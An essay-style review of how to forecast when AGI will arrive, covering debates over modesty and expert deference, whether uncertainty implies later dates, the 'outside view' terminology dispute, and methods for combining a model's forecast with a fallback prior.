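Yudkowsky's argument from religion is harder for Lewis to answer. Yudkowsky says that if everyone's opinion is equally good evidence, a modest person should assign a probability of perhaps 80% to God's existence, because most people believe in God. When he put this to someone who defended modesty, that person replied, "Just no." Yudkowsky asked why he couldn't say "just no" to an interpretation of quantum mechanics.

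Lewis gives the existence of God a probability of 10%. He discounts the number of believers because most did not reach their belief independently. Philosophers of religion mostly believe in God too, but he largely discounts them because believers are more likely to take up the subject. He gives more weight to the tendency of intelligent and well-informed people to be atheists, but doesn't go below 10% because some very able people are religious. Yudkowsky had already argued that if a modest person may choose to defer to the US National Academy of Sciences, a religious person may choose to defer to priests. Lewis concedes that deciding between groups of experts starts to look like taking an inside view, and that it leaves a lot of room for adjusting the answer.

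Yudkowsky's most general demand is that people use all the evidence they have. If you know that you have studied statistics and practised correcting your biases, you should estimate your accuracy given those facts. Lewis can agree in principle, because his ideal observer knows everything relevant. In practice, his method relies on other people's stated opinions for that information, and the coin example shows that averaging them can lose some of it. Lewis acknowledges in a note that straight averaging doesn't quite work and hopes for a more precise rule with much the same results.

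Deferring to experts is hard in practice when they haven't seen a new argument about AGI. A modest person has to predict what they would think of it, which is difficult without judging whether the argument is good. Lewis's best suggestion is to show it to them. If they hardly change their minds, that is evidence that the argument was weaker than it seemed.

Defenders of modesty often ask what would stop a crackpot from claiming the same right to disagree. Yudkowsky answers that no rule can prevent that, just as no programming language makes it difficult to write bad code. He says he would take modesty seriously if he saw modest people outperforming others. Lewis thinks the record favours modesty. He compares even people with a reputation for correctly disagreeing with experts to venture capitalists, who do better than chance but still lose most of their bets. Neither offered a systematic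 count of how often each approach succeeds.

### Who the experts on AGI are

Lewis's rule of thumb is to believe the plausible experts on a question if they agree, and otherwise to have little confidence in any answer. The first difficulty in applying this to AGI is identifying the experts. AI researchers know how current systems work, but most study a small part of the field and have little practice at forecasting. Professional forecasters are used to giving probabilities, but usually about much nearer events. Staff at leading laboratories may see results first, but their money and careers may depend on AGI arriving soon. Forecasting scores on past AI questions are a better basis than job titles for choosing between these groups.

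Lewis discusses a similar case from the early 1940s, in which someone wants to know whether explosives many orders of magnitude more powerful are on the way. Explosives experts would generally have said no, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said yes. Lewis suggests checking whether either group had persuaded the other, or whether a third party with access to both, such as a government, had taken sides. These are good checks, but the project was secret, so an ordinary person in 1943 could probably have consulted only the explosives experts, who were wrong. Outsiders judging AGI today face a milder form of this problem whenever laboratories keep their results secret.

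Selection can distort the average even if everyone is honest and well informed. Suppose 100 people examine the arguments about AGI, and 20 conclude that it will probably arrive within ten years. Of these 20, 16 find the subject so urgent that they go to work on it. Only 8 of the other 80 do. A survey of people in the field would then find that two-thirds expect AGI within ten years, although only a fifth of those who examined the arguments did. The survey would leave out the 76 people who didn't enter the field, whose views are also evidence.

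Lewis discounts philosophers of religion because their views may have influenced their choice of field. To be consistent, he would also have to discount people who chose to work on AGI, though not ignore them, because some may have chosen the work after seeing good evidence. Selection can also make the average forecast too late. If the academics who expect AGI soonest leave for private laboratories, a survey of universities will miss them. Asking people for their timelines before they enter the field and again some years later would be a useful check.

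One of Lewis's suggestions, which he credits to Eric Drexler, is to use your own judgement to divide a question into parts, then defer to the relevant experts on each part. In his example of space travel, astronomers and rocket scientists agreed about the acceleration a spacecraft would need, but only the rocket scientists knew whether anyone could produce it. This approach seems especially suitable for AGI. Chip engineers could estimate how much computing power will be available, AI researchers could estimate how quickly algorithms will improve, and lawyers or chemists could judge whether a given system could do their jobs. The division would still be an inside view, and someone who left out an important part would get a bad forecast however good the experts were.

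### Deferring to Yudkowsky

In practice, many people newly interested in AGI defer to a few well-known individuals. Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued against one case of this in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (June 2022). Yudkowsky had recently written that AI was almost certain to kill everyone. Garfinkel thought people should give this estimate no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the subject. He also noted that Yudkowsky had not asked for deference and had often warned against it.

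Some of the post's main examples are forecasts of dates, although its subject is risk. In an essay he last updated in 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and he expected it to lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he apparently believed that his own small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he still expected the decisive advance to come from a small group with a few deep insights and little computing power. Garfinkel contrasts this with the huge amounts of computing power and data behind later progress.

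Garfinkel called these examples cherry-picked and said that a full review would look better for Yudkowsky. In reflections he added under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, he also conceded that he had not supported his main conclusion well enough, because he had not weighed the bad predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and early insights. He still held that being first to take an idea seriously doesn't make someone the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers have had longer to think about the idea, but they may be attached to it, and they may have accepted it early because they were more confident than the evidence justified.

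Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that people who break new ground will have mixed records, and that most people with cleaner records had made no big claims that anyone could check. He also thought that Garfinkel's method would favour people who publish all-things-considered credences, which take other people's views into account, over people who publish their independent impressions, because the former are closer to the consensus and look less rash. Readers who defer to the first group would then be deferring to people who already defer to others.

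This is a real problem with comparing track records, but it doesn't fully excuse a bad prediction. If someone presents a date as their actual expectation and others act on it, it is fair to score it as a prediction. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. He thought people should correct for this but still give a lot of weight to Yudkowsky's general outlook, because deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

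Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, answered that this may suit people doing research but not people who have to make decisions now. A funder choosing between AI safety and preventing pandemics needs to know whether the chance of disaster from AI is 5% or 99%. Similarly, a student deciding whether to begin a long training program needs to know whether the chance of AGI within five years is 10% or 60%, which they can't learn from a list of interesting arguments.

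Ngo responded that people should combine plans instead of probabilities. Suppose a funder trusts one adviser who expects AGI in 2030 and another who expects it in 2060. Averaging the dates gives 2045, and a plan made for 2045 may suit neither case. The funder could instead put some money into work that would produce results by 2030 and some into training people for the 2050s. Shah thought this was reasonable but pointed out that the funder must still decide how much to trust each adviser. Lowering one adviser's share from 50% to 30% would move a fifth of the budget.

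A similar disagreement came up in the comments on *Ingroup Deference*. One person argued that people should very rarely use all-things-considered probabilities to make decisions. Another accepted that acting on an unlikely scenario can be worthwhile when others neglect it, but saw no reason to get its probability wrong. The second position seems better to me. Someone who thinks AGI by 2030 has only a 15% chance can still work full-time on preparing for it because few others are doing so.

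## Whether uncertainty is a reason to expect AGI later

People who expect AGI soon are often told to be humbler and therefore to expect it later. But being less confident about when AGI will arrive doesn't obviously mean expecting it later. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021), an imaginary dialogue mostly about forecasts based on the human brain, attacks that inference.

### The exchange with Humbali

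In a dialogue by Yudkowsky, a character called Humbali, who champions intellectual humility and the outside view, defends an Open Philanthropy report with a median of 2050. Yudkowsky's own character won't name a year but admits that his behaviour implies a median well before 2050. Humbali replies that Yudkowsky's forecast has lower entropy and that, to the extent Yudkowsky is wrong, this "should shift your probability distributions in the direction of maximum entropy", which Humbali takes to mean towards 2050.

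Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. If AGI is certain to arrive within 8 years and each year is equally likely, the entropy is 3 bits. If the period is 64 years, the entropy is 6 bits, and the median moves from 4 years away to 32. Humbali's argument sounds right for forecasts like these, which start today and can only widen toward later dates.

Yudkowsky replies by taking the argument further. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away has far more entropy than Humbali's own. If the chance of AGI is the same every year, that forecast gives only a 1.4% chance of AGI in the next thousand years. Humbali at first calls it too unconfident, but then admits that anyone who gave AGI a 1% chance this millennium would be overconfident. He concludes that a median of about 30 years is as uncertain as anybody could realistically be, which is what he already believed.

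A reader of the dialogue pointed out that a forecast can gain entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and become earlier at the same time. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the 2020s, then 15%, 25%, 35% and 20% for the next four decades (these numbers are invented). The median is about 2051. Giving each decade 20% maximizes the entropy over those five decades and makes the median earlier, at 2045.

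David Dalrymple, responding to the dialogue, explained that entropy also depends on how one counts the possibilities. Someone who treats each of the next thousand years as equally likely gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving within ten years. Someone who treats waits of under 10 years, 10 to 100 years and 100 to 1,000 years as equally likely puts that chance at 33%. Each can claim to be as uncertain as possible. If there is no final year, the first method has no most uncertain forecast, because one can always spread the probability over more years. Dalrymple thought Humbali began by treating all calendar years alike and, when this led to an absurd result, presented his own opinion as the neutral one.

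Humbali is an easy opponent, and one reader thought Yudkowsky was attacking a straw man. Yudkowsky said that Open Philanthropy had not argued this way. He had the idea after meeting somebody who seemed offended that he wasn't moving his estimate towards the foundation's. But his main point also holds against better opponents. He wrote that it is easy to admit you may be wrong and much harder to see in which direction you are probably wrong.

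### Widening a forecast around the same median

Two forecasters might both have a median of ten years from now for AGI, though only one of them is fairly sure of the answer. Suppose each also thinks the wait is as likely to be half the median as double it, and likewise for any other factor, as in a log-normal distribution.

| | Narrow forecast | Wide forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI within 3 years | 0.8% | 16% |
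| AGI within 10 years | 50% | 50% |
| AGI more than 30 years away | 1.4% | 18% |
| Middle 80% of the probability | 5 to 19 years | 2 to 47 years |
| Average wait | 11 years | 21 years |

The less confident forecaster gives about twenty times as much probability as the more confident one to AGI within three years, and about thirteen times as much to AGI more than thirty years away.

Uncertainty lengthens the average wait for AGI, because a few very late dates raise the average a lot and no date can come before today. Doubt therefore makes AGI look further off to someone who summarises a timeline by its average, but not to someone who uses the median. This is another reason to publish the whole distribution.

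### When doubt does move the median

Widening a forecast's range to reflect more uncertainty makes the median later once the range can't extend any further on the early side. Suppose someone expects AGI in two to four years, with every date in between equally likely, so the median is three years. They can widen the range to between zero and six years without changing the median. Allowing for an error of ten years either way would make the range run from seven years ago to thirteen years ahead. AGI hasn't arrived, so they have to drop the past dates, which leaves a range of zero to thirteen years and a median of six and a half.

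*Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, describes Kokotajlo's forecast for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of such AI by then. The median was 2030, and the middle 80% ran from 2027 to after 2050. The long tail of late dates put the median two years after the most likely year, but the forecast was still early by most people's standards.

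The median also moves later when a forecaster mixes in a prior centred on late dates. In 2021, Open Philanthropy used a method that ignored nearly all the details of AI and estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 13% by 2060. Suppose a forecaster's own model gave 50% and 90% for the same dates. Weighting the two equally gives 29% by 2036 and just over 51% by 2060, which moves the median more than twenty years later. Mixing in a prior can also raise a very low estimate, so the forecaster has to defend the choice of prior.

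Yudkowsky moves his own timelines a little later because he has noticed that events take longer than he expects. This is a good reason, since it is evidence about the direction of his past errors. He refuses to move towards 2050 in particular because he thinks the reasoning behind that date is bad. When Humbali says he should at least move towards other people's views, Yudkowsky asks which people. Humbali suggests himself or the people he spends time with.

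### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Some people treat ignorance as a reason to expect nothing unusual, instead of starting from a prior. Alexander named this mistake in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He described it as arguing that because a situation is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it, it will be fine. He thought people had made this argument about AI timelines for years, and wrote that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes turns out to happen soon.

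Alexander was criticizing an essay on extinction risk by Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody at the start of the printing press or fossil fuel eras foresaw their effects. Cowen called every particular future, including extinction, a distant possibility, and thought society should go ahead with AI. Alexander tried to find a stronger version of this argument and rejected three candidates.

The first candidate was that few things threaten humanity, so a new threat needs strong evidence. Alexander replied that if astronomers saw a hundred-mile alien starship approaching, the absence of similar disasters in the past would not be reassuring. He could also choose other past cases, such as the times a more intelligent human species replaced an earlier one. The second candidate was that there are many possible outcomes and disaster is only one of them. But anyone can make an outcome look unlikely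 by inventing more alternatives. The third was that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander compared this with doctors who said early in the coronavirus outbreak that there was no evidence of spread between people, before anyone had studied the question.

All three replies also apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. "No AGI before 2100" is a forecast too, and someone who says the future is unknowable has no more justification for it than for "AGI by 2030".

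Alexander would give 50% to a statement he knew nothing about, but this rule is less help with a timeline. For AGI, it would mean 50% by 2030 and also 50% by 2100, which leaves no chance of AGI arriving in the seventy years between. Forecasters need some information to choose between dates, however uncertain they feel.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander returned to the fallacy, using the 2050 forecast that Humbali had defended as an example. Critics had said the model behind it might be wrong, and took that as a reason to keep expecting a normal future. The model was wrong, but its date now looks about twenty years too late. This case shows that a model's errors can make its forecast too late, but one case can't show that they usually do.

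### The burden of proof

A more serious argument for later dates is that the world rarely changes suddenly. Most breakthroughs that people predict for a given year don't happen that year. A breakthrough usually needs many things to go right, and one unsolved problem can delay it. Someone who predicted every year from 1956 that AGI wouldn't arrive that year would have been right 65 times in a row by the end of 2020. The failed prophecies that taw pointed to are another reason to ask for better evidence than usual.

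Yudkowsky accepts part of this. Early in the dialogue, he says that anyone who claims to predict something new about the far future faces a significant burden of scepticism, and that predicting when it will happen is harder still. People foresaw nuclear weapons and powered flight, but not that they would arrive in 1945 and 1903. Two years before each invention arrived, he says, some people thought it was fifty years away. The burden therefore falls on people who confidently predict a late date as well as those who predict an early one.

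The number of years that have passed without AGI is also weaker evidence about decades than about single years. If AGI had a 3% chance of arriving each year, a forecaster who always said "not this year" would be right 97% of the time, yet the chance of AGI within thirty years would be 60%. The probability of 65 years in a row without AGI would be about 14% at that rate and 52% at a rate of 1% a year, so such a record favours the lower rate by less than four to one.

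Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021) that his first reaction to such forecasts had been that they were too wild. He thought this reaction usually reflects some simple way of looking at a claim that makes it seem very unlikely. For example, when a founder says that a start-up will be the next Google, a listener may think of all the start-ups that weren't. This gives a low starting probability, which the founder needs evidence to overcome.

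Karnofsky was forecasting AI that could automate essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. He gave it more than a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He then looked for starting probabilities that would make these figures unreasonable.

The most demanding test concerns Karnofsky's claim that this might be the most important century in history, to which he gave a 15% to 30% chance. If humanity lasts for thousands more centuries, a randomly chosen one has at most about a one in a thousand chance of being the most important. Karnofsky replied that this century isn't random, because civilisation is only about 10,000 years old and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history. These are fair points, but the test is stricter than an AGI forecast has to meet, because AGI could arrive this century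 without making it the most important one ever.

Open Philanthropy's prior uses how long people have worked on AI and how much effort they have put in, without considering how well the work is going. Under Laplace's rule of succession, 65 years of failure imply an 18.5% chance of success in the next 15 years, while 10,000 years of failure would imply 0.15%. A few decades without AGI are therefore only weak evidence against its arriving in the next few. The unmodified rule gives probabilities that are too high, since it would have put the chance of AGI in the first year at 50%. Open Philanthropy's central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 8%, with a range of 1% to 18%.

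To move from the prior's 13% by 2060 to Karnofsky's 50%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about seven times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Moving from 8% to 10% by 2036 takes evidence only 1.3 times as likely. Starting from one in a thousand, it would take evidence about 180 times as likely just to reach 15%. Karnofsky described the prior's figures as lower than his own but not much lower, which is true for 2036 and generous for 2060. Still, ordinary evidence about AI progress could be strong enough to supply the factor of seven.

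Karnofsky conceded more to an argument from economic growth. The world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, and the AI he had in mind could raise that to 100% a year or more. If such AI were close, one would expect growth to be speeding up already. He thought this argument was reasonable and said it made him especially sceptical of dates up to 2036. For later dates, he answered that growth had sped up over the longer run of history, the same pattern Hanson had used.

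He was less persuaded by the complaint that people have always overhyped AI. According to his organisation, expectations of human-level AI were too high from 1956 to about 1973, but the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow commercial software. He also distrusted any rule that would lead people to dismiss a transformation even if they were living through one.

Marginal Revolution's *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022) reproduces an email in which Karnofsky added that there were almost no specific arguments for dates after 2100. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who expect nothing to happen seldom write long reports arguing for that view.

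### What humility can support

General uncertainty supports a wide range of possible dates. Ord argues for a wide range because well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be sure of a narrow one, and many of them have wide distributions themselves. His own forecast has a median of 2038 and an 80% range from 3 to 100 years away. It is for AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He warns against treating this range as permission to choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't, even though it probably won't. In a July 2026 interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, he again said that a common mistake is to use "we don't know" as permission to carry on as usual.

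A narrower argument for a later median still holds if there is a reason to think the forecast is too early, such as a record of the forecaster's predictions coming true later than predicted, a well-supported prior with later dates, or signs that current AI lacks something important. The same kinds of evidence can also show that a forecast is too late.

This argument applies most strongly to very confident early forecasts. In the 2025 dialogue *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, Tsvi set out to argue that AGI isn't extremely likely within ten years. Suppose a forecaster has a median of four years and gives a 90% chance of AGI within ten. Widening the forecast around the same median could lower that 90% to 78%, but it would also raise the chance of AGI within one year from 3% to 12%. If the forecaster can see from today's systems that AGI won't arrive within a year, that 12% has to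 move to later dates, which pushes the median to almost five years.

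## Whether to drop the terms, and how to combine the two kinds of evidence

Someone who says that AGI is unlikely soon "on the outside view" may have counted past cases, or may only mean that AGI sounds like science fiction. In June 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo proposed that people stop saying "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method they are using. Two years earlier, after reading the research on forecasting tournaments, he had recommended taking the outside view far more often.

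Dropping the terms wouldn't settle how to forecast AGI. A forecaster would still need to combine evidence from past cases with evidence from an account of how AI progress happens to produce a single timeline.

### Two lists of methods

In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo listed what he remembered people calling outside and inside views in hundreds of conversations. The table gives the main entries.

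| Method | List | How someone might use it on AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Reference class forecasting | Outside | Count how often past technologies arrived within a few decades of the first serious work on them |
| Trend extrapolation | Outside | Extend the growth of the world economy until it reaches the speed AGI would bring |
| Combining several methods | Outside | Find a model compelling but give it only half the weight |
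| Correcting for bias | Outside | Choose a later date because people who expect AGI soon are more likely to join the field |
| Following the many | Outside | Adopt the median date from a survey of experts |
| Distrusting strange claims | Outside | Doubt AGI because it sounds like science fiction |
| Priors | Outside | Call AGI improbable from the start, sometimes on intuition alone |
| A detailed model of causes | Inside | Argue that language data and enough computing power will produce human-level intelligence |
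| Trend extrapolation with a reason | Inside | Extend the growth of computing power because it drives AI progress |
| Following the few | Inside | Adopt the date given by the people one trusts most |
| Detailed imagining | Inside | Picture today's systems with a trillion times more computing power and judge what they could do |
| Expertise in a field | Inside | Argue as a neuroscientist that AI will copy the brain's main principles within a decade |
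| Ajeya Cotra's timelines model | Both | Estimate when developers could afford the computing power to train an AI comparable to the brain |

Only reference class forecasting matches Kahneman and Lovallo's 1993 definition. Some of the other divisions between outside and inside views are odd. Following the opinions of many people counts as an outside view, but following the opinions of a few counts as an inside view. People are more likely to call extending a trend an outside view when the forecaster doesn't explain why that trend matters, because giving a reason makes it an inside view.

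Open Philanthropy's 2050 median comes from Cotra's Bio Anchors model. Kokotajlo explains that the model is an inside view compared with extrapolating economic growth, and an outside view compared with deferring to Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. Hanson could accept this, since he thinks the two views lie on a continuum. But a listener then learns little from either label unless the speaker states the comparison.

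Kokotajlo accepts that a pattern may connect the entries on each list, but he thinks he could shuffle the entries into several new pairs of lists that would be at least as principled.

### The borrowed reputation

Kokotajlo's main complaint is that people give anything they call an outside view the good reputation that reference class forecasting has earned. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term still involved a reference class. The rest often referred to intuition, deference or a dislike of strange conclusions.

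Correcting for bias is one example. A homeowner can correct a builder's optimistic estimate for a kitchen by checking how long ten other kitchens took, and those records determine the size of the correction. Suppose someone instead says that AI forecasters are biased towards early dates and adds ten years "on the outside view". The ten years came from intuition, and the speaker hasn't considered whether other biases, such as a wish to sound sensible, make forecasters' dates too late. Kokotajlo thinks this kind of correction can be legitimate, but the studies that support using reference classes don't support it.

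He says much the same about distrusting strange claims, which he calls the anti-weirdness heuristic. It is sometimes useful because many strange claims are false. But research on essays and Christmas shopping doesn't show how often strange claims about technology come true.

Kokotajlo considered asking people to return to the original meaning of "outside view", then decided that more specific words would work better. "On the outside view, AGI before 2035 is unlikely" could become "I'm deferring to a survey of researchers" or "this sounds too strange to me". A listener could then ask who was surveyed, or what seems strange. He recommends "analogy" for comparisons with only a few cases or looser similarities. He also wants people who talk about their priors to say whether these come from intuition, a model or a reference class.

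The term "reference class" at least prompts people to ask which class and why, while "the outside view" sounds as though there were only one. Somebody determined to mislead could still call any convenient comparison a reference class.

### What the reviewers said

One reviewer thought Kokotajlo was right to ask for precision but far too absolute. People also misuse "truth", "entropy" and "capitalism", but the concepts are still worth having. The reviewer thought many of the listed uses of the terms were valid, and had often reached better answers by remembering to take an outside view. The reviewer recommended "tabooing" the terms in the original LessWrong sense, which meant setting a word aside to see what one had meant by it, instead of giving them up for good. The reviewer conceded that enough misuse can make a term do more harm than good.

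Another reviewer agreed that calling Hanson's growth forecast an outside view had overstated its strength, but still found both terms useful. The reviewer thought that people use the methods on the outside list to find patterns and those on the inside list to find mechanisms, and that the inside methods rely on specific claims about how things work. In the reviewer's opinion, neither kind is automatically better or scientifically backed.

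That distinction explains much of the dispute over AGI, because Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about patterns and mechanisms. It explains the lists less well, because adopting a trusted friend's date for AGI counts as an inside view even though it requires no idea of any mechanism.

Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder proposal very sensible but stood by his own. He argued that a broad label saves time only if the category is useful and people agree on what it means, and he doubted both. He accepted that something might connect the entries on each list, but he saw no good evidence that the connection mattered for deciding what to believe.

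Neither side had much evidence about how calls to taboo the term affected actual conversations. The first reviewer remembered the phrase "taboo the outside view" generally making conversations worse. A commenter on *Taboo "Outside View"* wrote that citing the post in person had immediately improved a discussion. Kokotajlo, who had never come across anyone using the phrase, asked for examples and suggested that a poll would be ideal.

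In *Model Combination and Adjustment* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser had proposed the smaller change of saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view". He thought saying "the" favoured one reference class and tended to end conversations, while saying "an" encouraged people to discuss how much weight each class deserved. This addresses reference class tennis but not Kokotajlo's complaint, since people can still call a hunch "an outside view".

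### Averaging by feel

Kokotajlo also objected to a common way of making forecasts, which he had sometimes used himself. Forecasters make some outside-view estimates, add inside-view estimates if they feel they have enough expertise, and average them all with weights chosen by intuition. He denied that Philip Tetlock recommended this or that the forecasting tournaments supported it, especially when "outside view" can mean anything on the first list.

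Suppose a reference class gives a 15% chance of AGI by some date and a model gives 80%. A weighted average of the two can be anything between them, depending on the weights. Someone who already believed the chance was 50% could get that answer by giving the model a weight of 54%, and might not notice that they had chosen the weight to fit their belief.

Tetlock's own advice has more structure than the common recipe. As Kokotajlo summarises it, a forecaster breaks the question into parts where that helps, looks for reference classes for the parts, adjusts cautiously for other considerations, then tries other approaches and combines the results. The last step still requires judgement, so the difference is partly a matter of degree.

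In *Are Meta Views Outside Views?*, Hanson thought the simplest approach was to do as well as one can with each view and combine the results in some simple way. Doing better would require knowing when each kind of view tends to be more accurate, and he doubted that anyone knew much about this. But he suggested giving more weight to confident estimates and less to those from people with something to gain. Giving confident estimates more weight is risky for AGI, because people who are very sure of their answers are often wrong.

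### Starting from a reference class

A forecaster can use a reference class as the prior and update it on evidence about how AI progress happens, instead of averaging. Suppose the reference class again gives a 15% chance of AGI by some date, or odds of 3 to 17. The forecaster then learns that AI systems have taken over a large share of the research at a leading laboratory, and thinks this is five times as likely if AGI is coming by that date as if it isn't. The odds become 15 to 17, a probability of 47%. A second piece of evidence, equally strong and fully independent, would raise it to 82%.

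When separate pieces of evidence point the same way, updating on them can take a forecaster outside the range of the individual estimates, while an average always stays within it.

But the factor of five is hard to justify. To estimate it, the forecaster has to judge how often AI would do that much research in a world where AGI was still decades away, and nobody has a record of such worlds. Pieces of evidence about AI also overlap. If the same improvement in AI systems raises their test scores and lets them do more research, counting both in full overstates the evidence. And a forecaster who based the prior on recent AI progress can't then update on that progress, because the prior already includes it.

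Updating works best with separate observations, but a model that produces its own date for AGI has already combined a lot of evidence. The main question is then what to believe if the model is wrong.

### Allowing for a wrong model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, considered this problem for disasters with tiny calculated probabilities. One of their cases was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might destroy the Earth. They pointed out that a calculation gives the probability of an event only on the assumption that the argument behind it is sound. For the overall probability, one also needs the chance that the argument is unsound and the probability of the event in that case:

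P(X) = P(X | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(X | model unsound) × P(model unsound)

Here X is the event, and the vertical bar means "given that". In one of their examples, a report estimates the risk of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, the overall risk is just over one in a million. That is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

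For AGI, let X be its arrival by a certain date. A model gives this an 80% chance, the forecaster thinks the model is 60% likely to be sound, and without the model the forecaster would fall back on 15%. The overall probability is then:

0.80 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.48 + 0.06 = 0.54

So the answer is 54%. Even if the model were certain of AGI by that date, it could only raise the answer to 66%.

Ord and colleagues say the correction hardly matters for moderate probabilities, where it might change 10% to 10.001%, but they had in mind arguments that are very likely to be sound. A model of AGI is much more doubtful, so the correction can be large even when the model's probability isn't close to zero or one.

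The formula uses the same arithmetic as the weighted averages Kokotajlo criticised. But the weight is now the probability that a particular model is sound, which people can dispute by pointing to the model's assumptions and past predictions. A forecaster who simply assigns "the inside view" a weight of 60% gives people much less to examine.

### Choosing the fallback

Doubt about a model should usually move its answer back toward the estimate you would have started with, because a flaw is more likely to have pushed the answer away from that estimate than toward it. Scott Alexander explained why in an earlier post, *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*. He imagined an election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Someone who knew nothing else about the election would start at 50% and need good information to move far from there. If the model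 is flawed, the information is worse than it looked, and the answer should be closer to 50%.

His exception is a fair lottery with a billion players. Bob, one of the players, has a prior chance of winning of one in a billion. The possibility that we may have misunderstood the lottery gives no reason to raise that chance, because the rules could as easily be rigged against him as for him.

The fallback for AGI is therefore normally what the forecaster would believe without the model, and it depends on the date. It could come from a reference class, a simple trend or other people's forecasts.

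Learning that a model is wrong can also be evidence about the date. Suppose an unsound model makes AGI look too close three times out of four, and in those cases AGI has only a 5% chance of arriving by the chosen date. In the remaining cases, the model has missed something that speeds AI up, and the chance is 95%. The fallback probability is then 27.5%, which raises the overall forecast from 54% to 59%. A forecaster who always falls back on a cautious prior assumes that nearly all undiscovered mistakes make AGI look too close.

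### How far the answer moves

The table keeps the model's figure at 80% and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance that the model is sound | Fallback 5% | Fallback 15% | Fallback 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 28% | 48% |
| 40% | 35% | 41% | 56% |
| 60% | 50% | 54% | 64% |
| 80% | 65% | 67% | 72% |

Two people who accept the same model can therefore reasonably give forecasts of 28% and 72%. With a 15% fallback, every ten percentage points of extra trust in the model raises the forecast by 6.5 points. The fallback matters more when trust is low, so someone who doubts a model should spend more effort on estimating the fallback.

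It is hard to measure how far to trust an AGI model because nobody has a large set of them whose predicted dates have all passed. Ord and colleagues looked for rough substitutes. One study estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones do. This is a lower limit on the rate of serious errors, since many flawed papers are never retracted. A model that forecasts an unprecedented technology surely deserves more doubt than a typical medical paper, but the retraction rate doesn't show how much more.

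They recommend judging separately whether the background theory is adequate, whether the model applies it adequately to the case, and whether the calculations are correct. A forecaster might give an 85% chance that computing power and better algorithms are enough for AGI, a 75% chance that the model correctly turns them into the ability to do people's jobs, and a 95% chance that the code has no serious bug. Multiplying these gives about 61%. Being certain of the code would raise this only to 64%, so checking it further would do little for this forecaster.

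"Adequate" means accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for many calculations, though it is wrong about electrons. Similarly, a model that is usually off by five years may be good enough for forecasting whether AGI will arrive by 2060 but useless for forecasting whether it will arrive by 2028. A forecaster may therefore need to trust a model more for some dates than for others.

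A second model can help if it is independent of the first. If each has a 60% chance of being sound, the chance that both are unsound is 16%. But models of AGI often share data and assumptions, so one mistake could make both unsound.

The formula also treats a model as either sound or unsound, when it may be partly right. A commenter on *Model Combination and Adjustment* described a similar weakness in a standard machine learning method for averaging models. The method allows for doubt about which model is correct but assumes that exactly one is, and in tests it did worse than a version that included combinations of models. Several accounts of AI progress may each explain part of it, and a forecaster who has to pick one as true could lose information.

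### How forecasters combine evidence

Muehlhauser recommends first combining several outside views, weighted by relevance, and then carefully adjusting the result with an inside view. To choose a restaurant in San Francisco, he would consider online reviews, a friend's opinion and his own liking for Asian food. Suppose he then eats a miracle fruit, which makes sour food taste sweet for about an hour. The earlier evidence didn't account for this, so he should change his prediction about dinner. The example is a good model for an adjustment because he knows what the fruit does and roughly how long the effect lasts.

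His example from technology is closer to AGI. For decades, chips ran single sequences of instructions faster and faster, even as their design changed several times. An outside view suggested that this trend would continue. An inside view based on energy use and heat suggested that it would stop around 2005, and it broke down in 2004.

A commenter asked whether anyone had predicted this beforehand. A researcher working with Muehlhauser looked through the chip industry's planning reports and found that the industry had identified the main obstacles well in advance, with quite accurate dates. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the obstacles would stop progress. In its reports from 2001 to 2005, the industry still projected speeds that turned out to be far too high, though it described them as targets. Knowing the mechanism gave people good reason to doubt the trend, but not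 enough to conclude that it would end.

In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the forecaster Eli Lifland published both the model's result and his own adjusted one. With his settings, the model's median date for AI that could do all of an AI project's coding was late 2030. He moved it to mid-2032, mainly to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had also moved an earlier model's forecast later, from December 2028 to 2030, and was glad he had.

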